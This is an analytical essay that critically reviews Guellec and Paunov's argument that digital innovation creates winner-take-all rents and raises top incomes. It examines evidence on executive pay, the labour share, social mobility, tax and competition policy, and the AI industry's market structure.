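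A better manager makes the firm more productive. The firm passes on some of the saving in lower prices, which win it more customers, and keeps the rest as a higher markup. Its profit before the manager's pay is its variable costs multiplied by the amount by which the markup exceeds 1. For example, a firm with variable costs of $100 million and a markup of 1.20 makes a profit of $20 million. If a better manager raises the markup to 1.22 and expands the business so that variable costs reach $105 million, profit rises to $23.1 million. The higher markup adds $2 million at the old scale, and the larger scale adds $1 million at the old markup. The remaining $0.1 million comes from the two changes combined, and becomes negligible when the changes are very small. Bao and colleagues call the first two contributions the market power channel and the firm size channel. Firms bid for managers in a competitive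 market, so a manager's pay reflects both.

Bao, De Loecker and Eeckhout estimate their model separately for each year from 1994 to 2019, using listed American firms outside finance, insurance and property. They choose seven parameters so that a simulated economy of 10,000 markets matches seven observed statistics, such as the average markup and the spread of sales. Average chief executive pay rose from $3.34 million to $6.96 million over the period, in 2019 dollars. The market power channel accounts for 55.6% of the modelled growth and 48.0% of the actual growth. For the highest-ranked managers in 2019, it accounts for 80.3% of modelled pay. The estimates have barely changed since the first version of the paper, *Are Managers Paid for Market Power?* (2022), which put the share of growth at 57.8%.

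The model reproduces 65.6% of average pay. Bao and colleagues count this in its favour because they didn't fit the model to the distribution of pay. But the test is weaker than it sounds, because two of the seven facts they did fit are the average ratio of chief executive pay to sales and how that ratio changes with sales.

More importantly, the headline figure describes a channel and doesn't identify a cause. To look for causes, they hold everything at its 1994 value and change one part of the model at a time. Changing only the number of competitors in each market has a "relatively negligible" effect on average pay. Changing only the importance of managerial ability in production raises average pay by $2.29 million, or 73% of the modelled increase. On this account, managers became more valuable, and in markets with little competition much of that value appeared as higher markups. Guellec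 and Paunov argue that the process starts with changes in market structure, so this result supports their argument less than the headline figure does.

Digital technology may still be responsible. Bao and colleagues mention that better communication technology may have let managers handle more tasks, but they leave such deeper causes out of their analysis. Eeckhout asserts in a slide lecture, *Dominant Firms in the Digital Age* (2026), that fast technological change leads to market power, but he does not test the link there. Bao and colleagues also agree with earlier research that rejects an economy-wide increase in risk as the explanation for rising manager pay.

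### The labour share

If rents go to shareholders, the labour share (the part of value added that firms pay to workers) should fall. In the United States it was about 64% for decades after the Second World War and later dropped to 58%. Guellec and Paunov show that it fell in research-intensive American industries and held up in the least research-intensive ones. They also cite Autor and colleagues, who found larger falls in more concentrated industries.

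Their own test covers 27 OECD countries from 1995 to 2011. It asks whether the labour share falls more in patent-intensive industries than in others when a country's patenting grows:

log(labour share) = β × log(national patenting) × (industry's patent intensity) + controls

The controls cover skills, capital, finance, trade, trade unions and GDP. Further terms account for anything that affects all of a country's industries in a given year, such as a recession, or the same industry in every country. With all the controls, β is −0.064 (standard error 0.027). If patenting grows by 10%, the labour share in the most patent-intensive industry falls by about 0.6% relative to the least patent-intensive one, for example from 60% to 59.6%. A note under the results gives the effect of doubling patenting as 6.4%, but the correct figure is about 4.3% because both variables are in logarithms.

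This is weak evidence on digital innovation. The patent figures cover every kind of technology, including drugs and engines. The industries in the data appendix include basic metals, food, textiles, construction and retailing, but no software or other IT services. An industry's patent intensity is the percentage of its firms that hold at least one patent, as measured by World Bank surveys in 117 countries. A negative β therefore suggests that patented innovation lowers the labour share in fairly traditional industries. Software might have the same effect, but the regression can't show whether it does.

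The two versions of the paper also differ in which results they report. The working paper has seven columns, which add the controls step by step. In two of them, β is −0.049 with a standard error of 0.030, which isn't significant at the 10% level. Guellec's 2021 chapter leaves out those two columns without giving a reason. The missing estimates are close to the others in size, so the central result hardly depends on them, but someone who read only the chapter would think the result more robust than it is.

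Software also makes the labour share harder to measure. When statisticians count spending on software and research as investment, they add it to national income and credit it to the owners of capital. Guellec and Paunov report an estimate that a correction of this kind added $1 trillion to American income in 1999 and nothing to wages. Some of the fall in the labour share therefore depends on how statisticians classify this spending, although Guellec and Paunov think the official figures are more likely to understate the fall than to overstate it.

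Later research suggests that workers miss out on the gains from weak competition and also earn lower wages because of it. Deb, Eeckhout and colleagues (2024), in *Walras–Bowley Lecture*, used US Census data for 1997–2016 to estimate a model of market power and wages. They found that a less competitive market structure lowers the average wage by 12.2% for low-skilled workers and by 11.3% for high-skilled workers. So even if some star programmers share in the rents, skilled workers as a group lose nearly as large a share of their wages as low-skilled workers do. Like the work on manager pay, this is evidence about the effects of weaker competition, whatever its cause.

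### New winners and social mobility

Guellec and Paunov suggest that digital innovation might make societies more open if newcomers keep replacing established firms. The newcomers' founders and investors would move up the income distribution, and the previous winners would move down. The top 1% could then receive a larger share of income while more people had a chance of joining it.

Guellec and Paunov cite research by Kaplan and Rauh on the Forbes list of the 400 richest Americans. People on the 2011 list were less likely to have grown up wealthy than those on the 1982 list, and many had made their money in technology, finance or mass retailing. Aghion and colleagues found that upward mobility was higher in American states with more innovation-led growth.

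The Forbes list covers 400 people, and 87% of them had a college education in 2011, up from 77% in 1982. It may have become harder for someone without a degree to reach the top. A child born in the 1980s to parents in the poorest fifth of Americans had only a 7.5% chance of reaching the richest fifth. The comparison between states is more relevant to ordinary families, but states with more innovation may also have better schools or attract ambitious people.

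## Policy proposals, citations and the case of AI

Guellec and Paunov would rather governments prevent excessive rents in winner-take-all markets than tax them. In a policy section that appears in their 2017 working paper but not in the 2021 chapter, they favour opening markets to competitors through rules on patents, standards, data and platforms, and through support for small innovators. In their conference abstract, on the page for the NBER's *Measuring and Accounting for Innovation in the 21st Century* (2017), they say that rents above the level innovators need lead firms to seek rents instead of innovating.

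### The case against taxing rents

Guellec and Paunov give three reasons to doubt taxes as a remedy for inequality. Progressive income taxes exist in every OECD country but have done little to reduce inequality, and their effect has weakened in most countries. Firms can easily move software, patents and other intangible assets to low-tax countries. Finally, a tax on the rewards of innovation may discourage it. They accept that taxing pure monopoly gains heavily would be efficient, but think such gains are hard to tell apart from the rewards of productive work.

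The first reason is weak. Auten and Splinter estimate that the top 1% share rose two-thirds less after taxes and transfers than before them, while Piketty and colleagues estimate that it rose a fifth less. If taxes have become less redistributive, a government could also make them more so. The second reason is strong for company taxes, but weaker for taxes on shareholders and executives who live in the country. Guellec and Paunov themselves want governments to curb tax evasion by businesses.

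The third reason matters most. Suppose again that ten start-ups spend $10 million each and one of them wins a market worth $110 million. An investor who backed all ten makes a profit of $10 million. But the tax office sees a winner with a profit of $100 million on an outlay of $10 million, which looks like an enormous monopoly gain. If it takes half of that profit and gives the losers nothing, the investor gets back $60 million of the $100 million invested and won't fund the next ten.

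The best reply is that a tax doesn't need to separate the two kinds of rent if it treats losses in the same way as profits. Suppose the government pays half of every start-up's costs and takes half of all receipts. It pays out $50 million and collects $55 million. The investor also puts in $50 million and gets $55 million, a return of 10%, exactly as without the tax. With costs C, receipts R and a tax rate t:

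after-tax return = (1 − t)R / [(1 − t)C] − 1 = R/C − 1

The tax rate cancels out, so a project that was worth funding before the tax is still worth funding after it. The government collects its share of the rent whether the rent comes from a brilliant program or from captive customers. Economists call this a cash-flow tax. Founders can't deduct years of unpaid work, refunds encourage people to report false losses, and firms can still try to book their receipts abroad. Despite these problems, it shows that a tax doesn't have to punish innovation.

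Competition policy also faces the problem of separating good rents from bad ones. If a program costs nothing to copy, strong enough competition pushes its price towards zero, and the firm that wrote it can't recover its costs. An authority that makes a firm share its data has to judge how much rent innovators need, just as a tax authority does.

Some markets may also have little anti-competitive behaviour to remove. Guellec and Paunov acknowledge that digital economies of scale can create natural monopolies, where one firm can supply everybody more cheaply than several. An OECD working paper, *Labour share developments over the past two decades*, links falling labour shares partly to the growth of "superstar" firms that pay out little of their value added in wages. Many of these firms were new to the group of most productive firms, which the paper interprets as a sign of technological dynamism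 rather than anti-competitive forces. If that is right, stricter competition policy would remove only part of the rents, and governments could still tax the rest.

Taxes don't lower the prices that customers pay, though, so there is a good case for using both taxes and competition policy. Guellec and Paunov called competition and taxation complementary in their February draft, but had dropped that sentence by November.

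### How specific are the proposals?

Several of the proposals also became vaguer between February and November 2017.

| | February draft | November working paper |
|---|---|---|
| Taxes on innovation rents | Governments should limit them | They might deter investment |
| Patents | Consider narrower or shorter patents, and encourage markets for licences | Develop markets for licences |
| Personal data | Review the law on who holds the rights | The law on these rights matters more than it used to |
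| Platforms | Competition authorities urgently need a doctrine | No settled doctrine exists yet |

The abstract changed too. In the conference version, policy works by "eliminating" the conditions that allow firms to extract rents, and in the November version by "reducing" them. Guellec and Paunov don't explain any of these changes.

Their advice on research support is the most concrete. A tax credit for R&D normally reduces a firm's tax bill, so it does little for a start-up that makes losses and owes no tax. If the credit covers 30% of research spending, a profitable firm that spends €1 million saves €300,000, while a loss-making start-up that spends the same saves nothing that year. France pays such start-ups the credit in cash. The same principle makes a cash-flow tax harmless to innovation, although Guellec and Paunov don't make the connection.

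Guellec and Paunov also want governments to buy more from small firms. Risk-averse officials tend to prefer established suppliers, and bidding for contracts is expensive for newcomers. They cite the Small Business Innovation Research programme in the United States as a model, an existing scheme that other countries could copy. But if incumbents take over most successful start-ups, as Guellec and Paunov believe, some of the subsidised firms will end up strengthening the incumbents.

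The patent proposal shrank the most between the February and November versions. In February, Guellec and Paunov argued that digital firms already have other strong ways to keep rivals out, so governments could consider weakening patents to cut the excess return. The November version keeps only the idea of markets in which patent owners license their inventions for a fee. Such markets have trouble getting started because it is expensive to find the right patent and work out what it is worth. They might help a small inventor who has no means of production, but they would do much less for a firm that wants to challenge a dominant platform, because the platform's owner can refuse to sell it a licence. Technical standards share a heading with patents, but neither version proposes a specific change to them.

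Guellec and Paunov want the law on personal data to spread the benefits more equally and help competitors, while respecting privacy. These aims can require different rules. For example, making a social network pay each user $20 a year for their data would give users some of the rent but wouldn't help rivals. Competition might increase if users could take their data to another network, but nobody would be paid. Guellec and Paunov don't choose between such rules.

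Guellec and Paunov are vaguest about platforms. They note that competition authorities have handled only a few cases, and they welcome French and German work on a doctrine, but they don't say what it should contain. The biggest gap is on takeovers, where they describe how incumbents buy their challengers and quote a warning about it but propose no change to merger rules.

### Paunov on who benefits and who innovates

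Paunov is more hopeful in a World Bank blog post, *Making innovation benefit all*. She first points out that digital technology has benefited poorer people by helping them find good products at affordable prices and by improving education, health care and government services. She then repeats the argument about winner-take-all rents. She includes AI among the newer technologies that contribute to inclusive growth.

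Income shares largely miss the gains from free digital products. A free map or medical website is worth more, relative to income, to a poor household than to a rich one, but it doesn't raise the poor household's measured income. The gains from digital innovation may be large. In the volume that contains Guellec's chapter, David Byrne and Carol Corrado estimate that innovations in digital services for consumers, such as streaming and mobile internet, raised the consumer surplus of connected users by about $30,000 between 2004 and 2017, as reported in *Introduction to "Measuring and Accounting for Innovation in the Twenty-First Century"* (Corrado, Haskel and colleagues, 2021). Consumer surplus is the value people get from a product beyond what they pay for it. The estimate doesn't show how the gains divide between rich and poor, and people without a connection get none of them.

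Paunov's recommendations in the post concern who gets to innovate. The top 20% of regions in OECD countries account for 40% of R&D spending and half of patent applications. She warns that policies that reward excellence may favour these regions further. She recommends programmes for women, minorities, migrants and less innovative firms and regions, along with wider access to higher education and online courses.

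This would make the competition fairer without necessarily reducing the rents that winners earn. If a market has room for only one very profitable firm, a programme for women founders may change who owns that firm but leave the top 1%'s share of income the same. The working paper's proposals target the size of the rents more directly.

### Who cites the paper

There is little public record of the conference discussion. Corrado and colleagues, who edited the volume, thank seven discussants, including Shane Greenstein and Jonathan Haskel, but link only one of them to a specific paper, which is not this one. Guellec and Paunov thank Haskel, so he may have discussed theirs. The editors also report that two anonymous reviewers read the volume, so the 2021 chapter went through a form of review that the working paper had not.

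In their summary of the chapter, the editors wrongly suggest that the evidence on executive pay is international. They write that pay rose in "country-industries" where concentration rose, but the data on executives cover only listed American firms.

IDEAS, an index of economics research, lists 54 entries that cite Guellec and Paunov, or 43 once different versions of the same work are combined. Five of the 54 entries are for a single article on trade during the Covid-19 pandemic, co-written by Paunov. The related index EconPapers counts 41 citations of Guellec and Paunov's working paper and 12 of Guellec's chapter. Many of the citing works are about subjects far from top incomes, such as food security in China, bank risk-taking and teaching software for entrepreneurs. One of the closer ones is a US Census Bureau working paper by Astrid Marinoni and John Voorheis, *Who Gains from Creative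 Destruction?* (2019), on high-quality start-ups in the United States.

Economists at international institutions have also cited the paper, including in two working papers from the International Monetary Fund, *Technology and the Future of Work* (2018) and *For the Benefit of All* (2021), and one from the European Central Bank, *Digitalisation and the economy* (2023). The OECD, where Guellec and Paunov worked, published another paper that cites it, Pierce O'Reilly's *Tax policies for inclusive growth in a changing world* (2018). *For the Benefit of All* and O'Reilly's paper are about fiscal policy, the instrument Guellec and Paunov trust less. These are research papers, so the citations don't mean the institutions adopted the proposals.

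### Innovation and market power in OECD industries

One citing study comes close to testing part of the argument. Ugur (2024), in *Innovation, market power and the labour share*, used data on 31 industries in 12 OECD countries from 1995 to 2019. Ugur objects that most earlier studies look at either innovation or market power, although each can cause the other. He therefore estimates three relationships together:

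- innovation depends on markups;
- markups depend on innovation;
- the labour share depends on both.

He measures innovation by investment in knowledge assets as a share of value added. He uses two measures of the markup, one based on excess profits and the other on the gap between price and marginal cost.

The theory comes from a model by Philippe Aghion and colleagues. A firm that keeps innovating has a large technological lead and a high markup, μH. One that stops has a small lead and a low markup, μL. If innovation costs C, an established firm chooses this much of it:

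innovation effort = (1/μL − 1/μH) / C

A markup of μ leaves a share 1 − 1/μ of sales as profit. If leading firms have a markup of 1.5 and firms that have stopped innovating have a markup of 1.1, their profits are 33% and 9% of sales, so a leader gains 24 percentage points by continuing to innovate. If competition eliminates the profits of firms that have stopped, the gain rises to 33 points. If it cuts the leaders' markup to 1.2 instead, the gain falls to 8 points. In this model, competition encourages established firms to innovate when it reduces the laggards' profits and discourages them when it reduces the leaders' profits. This makes Guellec and Paunov's distinction between useful and excessive rents somewhat more precise. The effect on innovation as a whole is less certain, because profits at lagging firms also attract new entrants.

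Ugur found that market power and innovation increase each other and that both are associated with a lower labour share, but market power does more harm. Education and labour-market institutions, such as trade unions and employment protection, are together strong enough to reverse the effect of innovation but not the effect of market power. In a companion article, *Effects of innovation and markups on employment and labour share in OECD industries* (2024), Ugur reports that the direct effects of market power on employment and the labour share are always negative and large.

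Ugur's evidence supports Guellec and Paunov's view that innovation harms workers mainly when it produces market power. It also points to a weakness in their regression, which relates the labour share to patenting without controlling for markups and so can't separate the effect of patenting from that of markups. Ugur's evidence has limits too. His measure of innovation includes much besides software. And since value added consists of wages, the cost of capital and excess profits, an industry with higher excess profits will tend to have a lower labour share as a matter of arithmetic. This is less worrying because the results also hold with his other measure of markups.

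### AI patents and European workers

Minniti, Prettner and Venturini (2025), in *AI innovation and the labor share in European regions*, cite Guellec's chapter only in a list of studies that connect patents with inequality. Their results are still relevant because AI is clearly digital innovation, unlike many of the patents in Guellec and Paunov's regression. They studied how the labour share in European regions changed with AI patenting from 2000 onwards, controlling for other technologies, investment, productivity, demographic change and market concentration. In a later column, *AI and the Distribution of Income Between Capital and Labour*, Minniti, Prettner and colleagues (2026) give the coverage as 238 regions in 21 countries.

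Each doubling of a region's AI patenting lowers the labour share by 0.5% to 1.6%, which would take it from the average of 52% to between 51.7% and 51.2%. Minniti and colleagues estimate that actual AI development may have reduced the share by 0.09 to 0.31 percentage points. The effect is small, and most of the period studied came before chatbots and other modern language models.

Minniti and colleagues conclude that the concentration of the AI market doesn't drive the result, so the channel differs from the one that Guellec and Paunov propose. Highly and moderately skilled workers lose mainly because their wages fall relative to output, which suggests that AI substitutes for some of their work. For low-skilled workers, a small increase in employment partly offsets lower wages.

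But a regional study could easily miss winner-take-all rents. If a German firm pays an American company for software, the profit appears in the American company's accounts, and the shareholders may live anywhere. The study is therefore better evidence of AI's effect on local wages than of who owns the winning firms.

Minniti, Prettner and Venturini (2026) find that AI lowers the wage costs of high-skilled workers relative to low-skilled workers by nearly 7% on average. Lower relative wages and lower relative employment each account for about half of this fall. AI could therefore make pay more equal among workers while moving income from workers as a group to the owners of capital. The older account, in which computers mainly raise the pay of skilled workers, doesn't predict that combination.

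### Did data decide who leads in AI?

Guellec and Paunov say little about AI themselves. They generally expect a radical new technology to help newcomers, but in a footnote they treat AI as an exception. Its main players, they write, were the same as the internet's because both businesses depend on access to large amounts of data. They add that machine-learning algorithms learn from examples and so improve with more data, which strengthens the firms that hold it. Guellec kept the footnote in his 2021 chapter.

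In December 2026 the strongest publicly available models come from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, and of these only Google was a leading internet company in 2017. OpenAI and Anthropic started without a search engine or a social network full of private data, and trained their early language models largely on text from the open web, which other newcomers could also collect. Established firms have still shared in their success, since Microsoft invested heavily in OpenAI, and Amazon and Google in Anthropic. So the general rule about radical technologies has held up better than the exception, although a newcomer needs a great deal of money to compete.

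That need for money differs from the paper's account, in which software is cheap to develop and anyone with a good idea can enter. The computing cost of each answer also matters. Suppose a model costs $1 billion to train, regardless of use, and each answer costs one cent to compute. One company sells a trillion answers and its rival sells 100 billion.

| | Average cost, leader | Average cost, rival |
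|---|---|---|
| Ordinary software, no cost per use | 0.1 cents | 1.0 cents |
| AI model, one cent per use | 1.1 cents | 2.0 cents |

The rival's cost is ten times the leader's for ordinary software but less than twice the leader's for AI. The gap is 0.9 cents in both cases, so size remains an advantage. But Guellec and Paunov's tournament depends on firms being able to expand almost instantly. The leader in AI can't take over the whole market that fast, because producing ten times as many answers takes roughly ten times as much computing power.

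The leaders also face competition from open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. A downloaded model is a very pure case of digital non-rivalry, because a company selling access to it pays for computing but not for training. If a customer values the leading model only slightly more than a free one, the leader can't charge much above the cost of computing. It can charge a lot more for work that only the newest model can do.

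One of the clearest winners from AI so far is Nvidia, which designs the chips that train and run many AI models. Demand for these chips has made it extremely profitable. Its chip designs are non-rival, since one design can be used for millions of chips, but each chip needs materials and factory capacity. The profit belongs to Nvidia's shareholders, as Guellec and Paunov would expect. Their explanation of such profits fits Nvidia less well, because a shortage of computing power lets a chip seller charge high prices even though each additional chip costs money to make.
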